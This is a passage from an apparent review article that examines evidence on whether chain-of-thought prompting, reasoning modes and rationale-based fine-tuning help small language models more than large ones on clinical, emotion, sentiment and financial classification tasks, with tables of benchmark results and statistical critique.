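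Wu and colleagues then tried four more pairs of prompts on four models. Chain-of-thought lowered the score with every pair, by 1.2 to 3.4 points. All four models had at least 70 billion parameters, so the results for small models still depend on a single pair of prompts.

Giving models examples worked much better than prompting them to reason. In the benchmark paper, Wu and colleagues report that five randomly chosen examples raised the scores of 91 of the 95 models. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 29.0 to 43.5, above the 39.1 that Llama 3.1 70B reached with direct prompting. The 70B model rose to 50.5 with examples.

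### Capability and parameter count

To study the role of capability, the researchers sorted the models into five equal tiers by direct-prompting score. The table shows the average relative change they report for each tier, and the average change in points calculated from their appendix.

| Tier by direct score | Relative change | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | −5.8% | −2.4 |
| Second | −6.7% | −2.6 |
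| Third | −7.2% | −2.4 |
| Fourth | −8.6% | −2.4 |
| Weakest | −9.9% | −1.9 |

Weaker models lost a larger share of their scores, but not more points. For example, a loss of 2 points is 5% of a score of 40 and 10% of a score of 20.

Wu and colleagues report a linear relationship between capability and relative loss with an R² of 0.973, where 1 would mean a perfect fit. A straight line through the five tier averages in the table gives exactly this value, so the R² reflects those averages, which hide most of the differences between models. Across the individual models, tier accounts for only about 3% of the variance in relative change. The weakest tier's average loss is larger than the fourth tier's only because of BioMistral 7B, which lost 47% of its score. Without that model, the weakest tier's average loss would be 7.8%, smaller than the fourth tier's.

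The result is different when models are grouped by parameter count, since larger models don't always score higher. Llama 2 70B scored only 25.2 with direct prompting, while Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode on, scored 38.5. With reasoning prompts, the 39 open-weight models of up to 10 billion parameters lost 1.6 points on average, and the 51 larger ones lost 2.9. The small models therefore lost about 1.4 points less. The standard error of that difference is about 0.45 if the models are treated as independent, but many belong to the same families, so the true uncertainty is greater. The average relative losses were 6.6% for the small models and 8.6% for the larger ones.

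Comparisons within families mostly agree. Each cell below shows the overall score with direct prompting and then with chain-of-thought.

| Family | Small model | Large model | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B: 16.5 → 13.7 | 70B: 25.2 → 19.0 | +3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 29.0 → 29.4 | 70B: 39.1 → 35.1 | +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 31.3 → 30.2 | 72B: 41.6 → 38.9 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3, reasoning mode off | 8B: 33.9 → 33.3 | 235B: 39.2 → 38.0 | +0.6 |
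| Gemma 3 | 4B: 28.6 → 28.2 | 27B: 39.9 → 37.5 | +2.0 |

The difference is positive in all five rows, but only because the small models lost less than the large ones. Of the ten models, only Llama 3.1 8B gained, and its 0.4 points are well within the margin of error. The difference also depends on which large model is used for comparison. For Qwen3-8B, it would be +5.9 against Qwen3-32B, which lost 6.5 points, and −1.3 against Qwen3-30B-A3B, which gained 0.7.

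Small models may have lost less partly because their starting scores were already low. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.1 on finding medical terms with direct prompting, so reasoning could hardly lower its score. But in the three strongest tiers, where starting scores were higher, small models lost only 1.2 points on average, compared with 2.7 for the 44 larger open-weight models. Seven of the eight small models in those tiers are Qwen3 models or derived from one, so Qwen3's training may explain the smaller loss better than model size does.

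### Possible causes of the losses

The researchers first looked at the length of the reasoning in GPT-4o and three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. They divided each model's answers on each task into ten equal groups, from the shortest reasoning to the longest, and compared chain-of-thought with direct prompting on the same texts. As the reasoning got longer, the relative loss from chain-of-thought grew from roughly 5% to 15% for GPT-4o and from about 5% to 22% for MeLLaMA 70B, a medical model.

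Using the same texts in both conditions rules out the explanation that longer reasoning simply occurred on harder texts, which lower every score. It doesn't show that length caused the errors. Reasoning length was left to the models, and they may have written more on texts that were especially hard to reason about. Testing whether length causes errors would require randomly assigning short or long reasoning to the same texts.

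In the benchmark paper, Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern across models. Among recent models with at least 30 billion parameters, those that wrote more scored higher on English text classification. Both patterns can hold because a model that usually reasons at length may be better trained, even if its longest answers are its worst.

A second analysis measured how closely the reasoning followed the patient's record. A program extracted the medical concepts in the input, $C_x$, and in the reasoning, $C_r$, and calculated two quantities:

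$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_x|}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_r \cup C_x|}$$

If a record contains ten concepts and the reasoning mentions six of them plus two new ones, coverage is 6/10 and overlap is 6/12. Wu and colleagues found smaller losses where either number was higher. But the models also scored higher on those texts with direct prompting, when they wrote no reasoning, so high overlap is partly a sign of an easy text. Telling a model to cite the record more often might not improve its answers.

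Finally, OpenAI's o3 model evaluated the reasoning on three difficult tasks, one on predicting death and two on diagnosis. It checked for hallucination (claims without support in the record or in medical knowledge), omission of important facts, and incompleteness. The last column gives the loss on all 87 tasks.

| Model | Hallucination | Omission | Incompleteness | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
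| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 3.1 |
| MeLLaMA 70B | 27.5% | 87.8% | 96.8% | 3.1 |

A clinical expert checked a sample of 200 judgments and confirmed at least 97% of the errors that o3 had flagged. Few of its flags were therefore false alarms, but the check doesn't show how many errors it missed. Models with higher error rates also didn't always lose more points. GPT-4o hallucinated about a third as often as Qwen2.5-72B but lost more. This comparison is rough because the error rates come from only three tasks, but it doesn't support the idea that these errors explain the overall decline. Neither the length analysis nor the error analysis included a small model.

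### Unreadable answers and hidden reasoning

Some of the measured changes may come from how the benchmark handles unreadable answers. On tasks with fixed labels, Wu and colleagues replaced each unreadable answer with a random valid label. They note that several smaller and medical models gave fewer valid answers than the rest.

Suppose a small model labels 100 texts in a two-label task. With direct prompting, 40 answers are unreadable and 48 of the other 60 are right. Replacing the unreadable answers with random labels adds about 20 right answers, for an accuracy of about 68%. With chain-of-thought, 10 answers are unreadable and 66 of the other 90 are right. Random labels add about 5 more, for an accuracy of about 71%. The score rises by 3 points even though accuracy on readable answers falls from 80% to 73%.

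Chain-of-thought can have a much larger effect. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) reports that it raised one model's accuracy on contracts by 43.8 points, mainly because the model's direct answers were so often unreadable. In the same study, it lowered the accuracy of seven of the nine models on multiple-choice questions about case law by between 8.8 and 37.2 points.

Some models reason even when the prompt forbids it, which further weakens the direct baseline. BRIDGE lists 34 of its 95 models as reasoning models. For them, the experiment measures the effect of requesting more reasoning. Without them, the remaining 25 small models still lost less on average (1.7 points) than the 32 larger open-weight ones (3.2 points).

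Ordinary models can also reason without being asked. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 29 open-weight models on math and logic questions. Even when the prompt strictly forbade any working, the models wrote long answers to about a third of the math questions. The researchers therefore built a stricter baseline, in which they wrote the start of the answer and let the model add at most 16 tokens. On competition math, one leading commercial model's chain-of-thought gain was 2.7 points over the ordinary baseline and 16.0 over the strict one.

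The choice of baseline also affected the comparison by size. Ariel and colleagues tested, in eight series of models, whether chain-of-thought helps larger models more. On competition math, it did in seven series with the ordinary baseline and in four with the strict one. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks, it did in six series with the ordinary baseline and in all eight with the strict one. Wu and colleagues used only an ordinary baseline. Assigning clinical labels takes less calculation than solving math problems, so the baseline may matter less there, but a strict one could still change which models appear to lose most.

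### Classification with the reasoning mode on

The losses above cover all 87 tasks. Neither paper gives numerical chain-of-thought scores for classification alone, and BRIDGE shows them only as bars, for 12 leading models. But BRIDGE's table of direct-prompting scores by task type includes Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode off and on. This allows a comparison of small and large models on classification, although it tests a trained reasoning phase instead of a prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with the mode off and then with it on.

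| Qwen3 model | Text classification | Inference between passages | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 32.3 → 44.6 | 51.4 → 65.1 | 22.7 → 24.8 |
| 1.7B | 39.4 → 50.3 | 59.9 → 75.9 | 28.5 → 31.9 |
| 4B | 58.3 → 65.7 | 76.8 → 82.7 | 42.6 → 36.5 |
| 8B | 61.7 → 67.4 | 81.1 → 81.3 | 46.0 → 39.9 |
| 14B | 63.8 → 67.9 | 83.5 → 83.3 | 44.4 → 40.7 |
| 30B-A3B | 62.5 → 68.4 | 81.3 → 83.8 | 42.4 → 37.7 |
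| 32B | 65.5 → 67.9 | 86.5 → 85.4 | 44.6 → 40.2 |
| 235B | 66.8 → 68.4 | 83.8 → 85.3 | 46.9 → 37.9 |

Every model improved on text classification, and the gain shrank from 12.3 points for the smallest model to 1.6 for the largest. The 30B-A3B model was an exception, gaining 5.9 points, perhaps because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. The 8-billion-parameter model with the mode on scored slightly higher than the 235-billion-parameter model with it off.

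The reasoning mode removed about 18% of the three smallest models' errors and 15% of the 8-billion-parameter model's, but only 5% of the largest model's. A lack of room to improve therefore can't fully explain the large models' small gains. This is the clearest evidence so far that reasoning can help small models more on classification.

The evidence comes from only one family of models, and some of the smallest models' gains may come from fewer unreadable answers. The benefit also depends on the task. On semantic similarity, which involves judging how close two sentences or notes are in meaning, the mode lowered the accuracy of every model with 4 billion or more parameters.

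The chain-of-thought prompt had a very different effect on the same Qwen3 models. Over all 87 tasks, the reasoning mode raised Qwen3-8B's score from 33.9 to 40.0, while the prompt lowered it to 33.3. In the benchmark paper, Wu and colleagues suggest that chain-of-thought fails because models lack the medical knowledge to support several steps of reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model presumably has much the same knowledge in both modes, so training in how to reason may matter more.

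The form of the output may matter too. With the mode on, the model reasons first and can then give only the answer, as the direct prompt requires. The chain-of-thought prompt puts a detailed analysis in the answer itself, which the parser can misread. Qwen3-8B scored 37.1 with both together, 2.9 points lower than with the mode alone.

### Later clinical studies

A reasoning mode does not help with every clinical task. Faisal (2026), in *When Reasoning Hurts*, had three models write structured medical notes from 326 conversations between doctors and patients. Scores combined seven automatic measures of similarity to a reference note, on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning reasoning on lowered the score of GPT-5.4 from 0.515 to 0.454, DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 0.506 to 0.500, and the small Gemma-4-E4B from 0.498 to 0.494. The small model again lost the least. But writing a note requires the model to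 condense and organize a conversation, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that involve choosing a label.

The 2026 studies that report gains from clinical reasoning in small models trained the models to reason clinically. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) reports that its method raised accuracy on psychiatric questions by 5.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.9 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. The gains were only about 1.9 and 1.3 points over the same models after more standard training, so most of the improvement did not depend on the new method. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) trained a model to cite evidence from patient records as it reasons. The trained model outperformed an untrained Qwen3-1.7B on two laboratory questions absent from its training. That comparison combines the effects of training, reasoning and a different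 way of reading the record, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that a step-by-step prompt alone usually lowers clinical scores.

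## Sentiment and emotion: switching reasoning on and off in the same model

Turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode helped small models more than large ones on clinical text classification, but it helped larger models more on a test with 27 emotions. Huang and Wang (2026) ran the emotion test and two tests on reviews in *Task Complexity Matters*, and concluded that reasoning helps when a task has many classes. Their results are better evidence about the effect of model size than about the effect of the number of classes.

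### What the switch changes

A model with a reasoning mode can label the same texts with and without written reasoning, using the same parameters. This isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing a reasoning model with a different model that answers directly. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how the switch works in Qwen3. With the mode on, the model writes its reasoning inside a marked block and then answers. To turn the mode off, the program inserts an empty block, and the model continues with the answer. Qwen's developers trained it to respond directly after an empty block, so it should be less likely to reason than a model that is only told not to in its prompt.

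The reasoning mode also differs from a chain-of-thought prompt because developers trained these models to reason before they answer. The clinical results showed that a gain from one doesn't imply a gain from the other.

Differences between model sizes are harder to interpret than differences between modes within one model. Qwen's developers trained both modes directly into the 32-billion- and 235-billion-parameter models, then used those two to teach both modes to the models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A difference between the 14-billion and 32-billion models could therefore come from training as well as size.

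### Seven models on reviews and emotions

Huang and Wang switched reasoning on and off in four Qwen3 models, two Granite 3.3 models from IBM, and Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model that Mistral trained with reinforcement learning to reason. The models labeled film reviews as positive or negative, sorted Amazon product reviews into five classes from strongly negative to strongly positive, and assigned one of 27 emotions to each short social media text. The prompt asked for a label and then a brief explanation, so with reasoning off, the explanation normally came too late to affect the label.

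The table shows how much turning reasoning on changed F1, on a 100-point scale, when the prompt had no demonstrations. For the product reviews and emotions, the researchers used weighted F1, which gives common classes more weight than rare ones.

| Model | Film reviews (2 classes) | Product reviews (5 classes) | Emotions (27 classes) | Emotion score, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B | +0.1 | −10.2 | −6.1 | 32.2 → 26.1 |
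| Qwen3-4B | +0.5 | −6.0 | +1.1 | 37.5 → 38.7 |
| Granite 8B | −0.9 | −2.5 | +2.8 | 28.9 → 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.5 | +6.8 | +2.6 | 35.8 → 38.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.6 | +4.2 | +6.5 | 36.1 → 42.6 |
| Magistral 24B | +2.1 | +12.2 | +16.0 | 22.0 → 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.5 | −0.7 | +6.9 | 34.7 → 41.6 |

On film reviews, reasoning changed scores little because every model already scored at least 94.8 without it. On emotion classification, the four small models gained 0.1 points on average, while the three larger ones gained 9.8. On product reviews, the small models' average gain was 8.2 points lower than the larger models'. Both results go against the claim that small models benefit more.

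Two models account for much of the difference in gains. Without reasoning, Magistral scored far below the others on emotions, and with reasoning it only matched Qwen3-4B. Its training may have left it poor at answering without reasoning, which would inflate its gain. Granite 2B did much worse with reasoning on both tasks. Excluding these two models shrinks the difference to −4.5 on emotions and −2.3 on product reviews. The product-review figure is weak evidence because the Qwen3 results on that task show no pattern by model size.

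The Qwen3 results on emotions are the strongest evidence that larger models gained more. With reasoning off, all four models scored between 34.7 and 37.5, and the smallest model scored highest. They had about the same room to improve, so a ceiling effect can't explain why the gain from reasoning rose from 1.1 points at 4 billion parameters to 6.9 at 32 billion. The gain also rose from 1.1 to 6.5 points among the three models that learned their reasoning from larger ones, so differences in training can't explain the whole pattern. Huang and Wang report one score per setting with no margin of error, so gains of one to three points could be chance.

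The same four models showed the opposite pattern in Wu and colleagues' clinical benchmark:

| Gain from reasoning mode | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical text classification (accuracy) | +7.4 | +5.7 | +4.1 | +2.4 |
| Emotions (weighted F1) | +1.1 | +2.6 | +6.5 | +6.9 |

On the clinical tasks, the smaller models started lower, but with reasoning all four models finished within about two points of each other. On the emotion task, all four started level, and the larger two moved ahead with reasoning. So whether smaller or larger models gain more can depend on the task, even with the same models and the same way of turning reasoning on.

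*PerSo* (2026) partly supports the emotion result with newer models. It tests Qwen3.5 models of 4, 35 and 397 billion parameters on conversations in which one person tries to persuade another. Reasoning raised accuracy at recognizing emotions from 35.75% to 41.25% for the 35-billion model and from 41.0% to 48.75% for the largest, but the paper does not report a gain for the smallest. With reasoning, all three models were slightly worse at recognizing intentions, and only the smallest improved on a question about behavior.

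*AstroAlertBench* (2026), which tests five-way classification of astronomical events from images and other data, also reports larger gains for stronger models. But this comparison includes only the models that reasoning helped, so it doesn't show how often reasoning harmed weaker models.

### Adding demonstrations

Huang and Wang also put 5 to 50 demonstrations in the prompt and reported the best score for each mode. With demonstrations, 11 of the 14 gains in the zero-shot table shrank, one stayed the same and two grew slightly.

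Adding demonstrations reduced the benefit of reasoning most on product reviews. Qwen3-8B's gain from reasoning fell from 6.8 points to 0.3, and Magistral's gain of 12.2 became a loss of 0.9. Demonstrations alone raised Qwen3-8B from 71.1 to 84.5, about twice the gain from reasoning alone. The boundary between "positive" and "strongly positive" is a convention that a model can learn more easily from examples than by thinking about a single review.

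Reasoning still helped with emotion classification. The average gain across the seven models fell only from 4.3 points to 3.4, and the larger models still gained more, averaging 7.2 points against 0.6 for the small ones. Qwen3-32B scored 45.9 with demonstrations and reasoning, compared with 39.8 with demonstrations alone.

For someone limited to a small model, adding demonstrations was a better choice than turning on reasoning. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on emotions with demonstrations and no reasoning, slightly more than Qwen3-32B scored with reasoning and no demonstrations. Without demonstrations, reasoning made Qwen3-8B take 7.6 times as long per text on emotions and Magistral almost 26 times as long. These comparisons slightly favor demonstrations, because the researchers picked the best of several prompt lengths after seeing the scores.

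### Reasoning models and their base models

Huang and Wang separately compared DeepSeek's reasoning models with the models they treat as their bases. DeepSeek had trained Llama and Qwen2.5 models on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model, which is called distillation. The two models in each pair have different parameters, so the results combine the effect of the extra training with the effect of reasoning when answering.

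| Base model → reasoning model, no demonstrations | Film reviews | Product reviews | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → distilled 8B | −5.3 | −8.9 | −6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → distilled 14B | −1.5 | −12.8 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → distilled 32B | −1.8 | +5.2 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → distilled 70B | −0.9 | −18.4 | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | −19.9 | −3.3 | +3.7 |

The abstract reports a 19.9-point drop as the largest loss on binary classification, alongside a 16-point gain on emotions. The gain comes from comparing Magistral with reasoning on and off, whereas the drop is the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, two models with different parameters. Huang and Wang also include R1 in their average for distilled models, although it isn't one. Without R1, the average loss on film reviews falls from 5.9 points to 2.4.

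With demonstrations, R1 and V3 both scored 99.3 on film reviews. R1 could evidently tell positive reviews from negative ones, so its zero-shot score of 78.0 may reflect trouble with the answer format.

The table includes only one small distilled model, which has 8 billion parameters. Relative to its base, it lost more than the three larger distilled models did on average on film reviews and emotions, and about the same on product reviews. With demonstrations added, the results on emotions again favored the larger models. The 8-billion and 14-billion distilled models still trailed their bases by about a point, while the 32-billion and 70-billion ones led theirs by 3.2 and 4.8 points.

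### Does the number of classes explain the effect?

Huang and Wang combine the two comparisons and report that reasoning lowered F1 by 4.8 points with two classes and 3.6 with five, but raised it by 2.0 with 27 classes. They take this trend as evidence that reasoning helps more as the number of classes grows.

Considered alone, the reasoning mode helped most on the 27-class emotion task, but its benefit did not rise steadily with the number of classes. The average zero-shot gain was 0.5 points with two classes, 0.5 with five and 4.3 with 27. With the best number of demonstrations, the changes were −0.3, −3.0 and +3.4 points.

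A few failed runs probably also distort the combined figures. On film reviews, the scores without reasoning had a standard deviation of 20.8 points, even though every zero-shot and best score was above 94. A few near-zero scores at other numbers of demonstrations would produce a spread that wide. Such scores are more likely to come from unreadable answers than from a model failing to recognize a positive review.

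Huang and Wang acknowledge that their datasets also differ in subject and style, but argue that these differences are unlikely to explain a pattern that appears across seven model families. This argument is weak because every family labeled the same three datasets. If the emotion task benefited for some other reason, such as the subtlety of its texts, the benefit would still appear in every family. The datasets also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. No model could gain more than about five points on film reviews, while every model started below 40 on emotions.

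Results from other tasks count against a simple rule about the number of classes. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, had three small Qwen3 models choose the better of two responses to an instruction, in both orders. This is a two-way choice, yet reasoning raised average accuracy over four categories by 10.1 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 10.3 for the 1.7-billion one and 10.6 for the 4-billion one. The sampling settings also differed slightly between the modes, but that is unlikely to account for gains of this size. The categories varied widely:

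| Accuracy, reasoning off → on | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
| Reasoning problems | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

On two-option tasks, the gain from reasoning ranged from almost nothing on safety to about 20 points on reasoning problems. On safety, a written list of criteria helped the two larger models far more than reasoning did, and raised Qwen3-4B to 95.3%.

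The two chat categories also suggest why small models sometimes gain more and sometimes less. On ordinary chat, the smallest model gained most, because the others had little room to improve. On difficult chat, the two smallest models started at nearly the same level, slightly below chance, and only the larger of the two gained much. Reasoning may help only when a task is neither too hard for the model nor so easy that the model already gets it right. This would fit both the clinical and the emotion results, although all three models here are small.

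Having many classes doesn't guarantee that reasoning helps, either. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) examines how well models code German tumor diagnoses, a task with a very large set of possible codes. Qwen3's reasoning mode often lowered accuracy and took more than 100 times as long as answering directly. A model that hasn't learned a code can hardly deduce it by reasoning. Guo and colleagues also found that reasoning was worth the extra computation more often for two-label irony and sarcasm detection than for sorting questions into six types.

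A better test would keep the texts fixed and change only the labels. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) did something similar for word meanings in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, though they did not compare reasoning modes. When they scored the same predictions against broad groups of senses instead of fine dictionary senses, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 82.7% to 92.3%. Researchers could likewise merge the 27 emotions into a few broad groups and run each model on both lists, with reasoning on and off. If the gain from reasoning shrank with the shorter list, the number of classes, or at least the fineness of the distinctions, would be a more convincing explanation.

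### Tutoring dialogues

Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3-14B on a three-label task. The model read a math dialogue between a student and a tutor and judged the tutor's reply on four questions, such as whether it identified the student's mistake. It answered each question with "yes", "no" or "to some extent". Each test set had about 500 dialogues.

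| Macro-F1, no demonstrations | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Locates the mistake | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Gives useful guidance | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gives a clear next step | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Bhalerao and colleagues call the effect negligible, but they mark the drop on identifying mistakes as statistically significant. They also describe the experiment as a controlled toggle, although turning reasoning on also changed the prompt, which then included an instruction to think step by step and suggestions about what to examine first. The loss could come from that wording, because a similar instruction lowered Qwen3-8B's clinical score when reasoning was already on.

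Reasoning mode hurt performance much more after the researchers fine-tuned the model on labeled dialogues. The score for identifying mistakes was 0.72 with reasoning off and 0.22 with it on. The fine-tuned model left its reasoning block empty and wrote out solutions to the student's math problem instead of a label, so the low score reflects a failure to answer the question, not poor reasoning about the tutor. The researchers tested the mode only in this one model, which is above the 10-billion-parameter limit for small models, so the study can't show whether small models gain more than large ones.

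### Financial sentiment

Studies of financial sentiment mostly find no benefit from reasoning, but they compare prompts or different models instead of turning reasoning on and off in the same model. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (Vamvourellis and Mehta, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on 4,845 sentences from financial news, which people with financial knowledge had labeled positive, neutral or negative. The accuracies below are calculated from the paper's tables of right and wrong answers.

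| Model | Direct prompt | Short chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.5% | 67.2% |
| o3-mini | 67.4% | 65.6% |

The o3-mini model reasons internally whatever the prompt, so even its direct score reflects reasoning. For GPT-4.1, most of the loss came from neutral sentences. Chain-of-thought prompting worsened the model's bias toward the positive label. Neutral sentences mislabeled as positive rose from 14.4% to 21.1% of all sentences, while the model recognized slightly more of the truly positive ones.

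The loss was largest on sentences that all annotators labeled the same way. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 fell from 0.890 to 0.776 on these sentences and from 0.552 to 0.504 on the most disputed ones. When the model gave its label first and explained it afterwards, it scored 0.830 on the unanimously labeled sentences, so part of the loss remained even when the explanation could not affect the label.

Some of these errors are defensible readings of the text. Annotators usually labeled a 1% rise in sales as positive, while models with longer reasoning sometimes called it neutral because such a small rise might not matter. The labels reflect annotators' quick readings of the text, and reasoning can lead a model to a different one.

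*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports a similar effect. People usually take "some" to mean "some but not all", and turning on reasoning made Qwen3-4B adopt that reading 37 percentage points less often. For other words, such as "warm" taken to mean "not hot", the effect depended on model size. Reasoning made this kind of reading 7.7 points less common in Qwen3-4B, but 5.5 points more common in Qwen3-8B and 4.0 points more common in Qwen3-32B. If sentiment labels depend on such readings, reasoning may hurt the smallest models most, although nobody has tested this link directly.

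Small models can do well on financial sentiment without reasoning. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) tested four of them on the 2,264 undisputed sentences from the same collection. Qwen2.5 3B reached a macro-F1 of 90.7, about the same as GPT-4o's 89.5 with a direct prompt in the earlier study. The prompts differed, but a specialized financial model scored 89.7 in both studies, so the test sets are closely comparable. Size alone did not determine the results, since Qwen2.5 3B beat the larger Mistral 7B (88.6) as well as Llama 3.2 3B (81.8) and Gemma 3 1B (73.1).

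*Does Explicit Reasoning Help in Finance?* covers open and commercial models and likewise reports little or no gain from reasoning on sentiment and news headlines. Carefully written instructions improved scores more consistently. None of these financial studies reports separate gains for small and large models, so they don't show which size reasoning helps more.

### When false alarms are costly

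A gain in accuracy can hide a loss that matters more to the user. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested models on two-label tasks, deciding whether a text is safe and whether an answer is faithful to its source. Reasoning tended to raise accuracy. But a company that filters messages may tolerate wrongly blocking only 1% of the safe ones. To meet that limit, it blocks a message only when the model assigns a high enough probability to "unsafe".

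Under that 1% limit, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Qwen's developers, caught 30.6% of unsafe texts on average with its reasoning disabled and 16.8% with it enabled. Reasoning pushed the model's probabilities toward 0 or 1, even when its answer was wrong. A stricter threshold can't filter out errors when the model assigns them near-certain probabilities. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised the probability that a harmless message was unsafe from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

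The effect varied by dataset. On questions about COVID-19 research, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unfaithful answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it, under the same limit. Averaging the probabilities from the two modes raised this to 79.2%, and generally matched or beat the better mode on the other faithfulness datasets. Averaging requires running the model twice on each text and having access to its token probabilities, which a downloaded open-weight model provides.

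## Fine-tuning small models, with and without teacher rationales

Most of the methods so far leave the model's parameters unchanged. Someone who has labeled texts can instead fine-tune a small model, adjusting its parameters until it gives the right labels on those texts. The training data can also include a teacher's rationales, but in classification these often lower accuracy, and labels alone can work well. In the dementia study, three small models fine-tuned only on labels scored higher than they did with any prompt.

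### How rationales become training data

The teacher reads each training text and writes a rationale and a label. A program discards the rationales that lead to a wrong label, and the small model, or student, trains on the rest.

Researchers can give the teacher model the correct answer before it writes a rationale. Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) did this with PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*. The share of rationales that ended in the right answer rose from 60.0% to 79.4%, mostly because PaLM corrected a wrong or missing step.

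Filtering has two drawbacks. It removes the texts the teacher found hardest, and it is a weak check with only two labels, because faulty reasoning often reaches the right label by chance.

The student can learn from a rationale in several ways. Here is what it would learn to write for the invented message about the cancelled train:

| Training format | Student's output |
|---|---|
| Labels only | "ironic" |
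| Rationale first | "A cancelled train is bad luck, and the writer claims to love it. Answer: ironic" |
| Label first | "Answer: ironic. A cancelled train is bad luck, and the writer claims to love it." |
| Two tasks | The label if the input starts with "[label]", the rationale if it starts with "[rationale]" |

With the rationale-first format, the student has to write out its reasons for every new text. With the label-first format, the program can stop it after the label. The two-task format comes from Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*. Training minimizes the sum of two errors:

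$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

Each error is large when the student gives the correct tokens a low probability, and $\lambda$ sets how much the rationale counts, so that a fifty-word rationale doesn't outweigh a one-word label. After training, the user requests only the label, so the rationales add no computation per text.

### Results from 2022 and 2023

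Magister and colleagues used the rationale-first format with T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model. Compared with training on answers alone, training on PaLM's rationales raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 8.1% to 22.0%. On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, PaLM's rationales lowered accuracy from 68.12% to 67.15%, and GPT-3's rationales lowered it to 63.77%. Magister and colleagues report a rise to 71.98% in the paper's text, but their results table shows that this score came from reasoning steps supplied with the dataset. All four StrategyQA scores are consistent with a test set of 207 questions, so the model answered two fewer questions correctly with PaLM's rationales than with answers alone.

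*Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Li, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) reports training much smaller students, of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. For each question, 30 rationales were sampled from GPT-3, and the 34% to 45% that led to wrong answers were discarded. Training with rationales rather than labels alone raised the largest student's score from 63.0% to 67.0% on CommonsenseQA, and from 60.2% to 67.0% on OpenBookQA, a science test with four options. With only one rationale per question, its OpenBookQA score fell to 50.0%. It gained almost 25 points on QuaRel, a two-option test, but the baseline is doubtful because the student scored higher with GPT-3's imperfect labels (65.6%) than with the true ones (59.0%).

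Hsieh and colleagues compared the formats directly, using a T5 student with 220 million parameters and rationales from PaLM. The table gives accuracy in percent. In e-SNLI and ANLI, the model judges whether one sentence implies another, and SVAMP contains math problems.

| Task | Labels only | Rationale first | Two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 88.4 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| ANLI | 43.6 | 43.5 | 49.6 |
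| CommonsenseQA | 62.2 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| SVAMP | 62.6 | 63.0 | 65.5 |

The rationale-first format made little difference, while the two-task format helped on every task, by 6 points on ANLI and about 1 on e-SNLI. A two-task student trained on an eighth of the e-SNLI data also did better than a label-only student trained on all of it. This is the strongest evidence for rationales in classification, but the student is tiny by current standards, and later studies with 7-billion-parameter students mostly used other formats.

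### Eighteen tasks with a 7-billion-parameter student

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, tested the rationale-first format with Llama 2 7B on 18 tasks. They collected 20,000 training examples for each task and had GPT-3.5 write the rationales, giving it up to ten attempts to reach the right label. They trained one copy of the model on labels alone and another on rationales and labels, then took a vote over ten sampled answers from each.

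Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four sets of math problems, and also raised it on two sets of school science questions. They lowered it on 11 of the other 12 tasks, which included sentiment, news topics and paraphrase.

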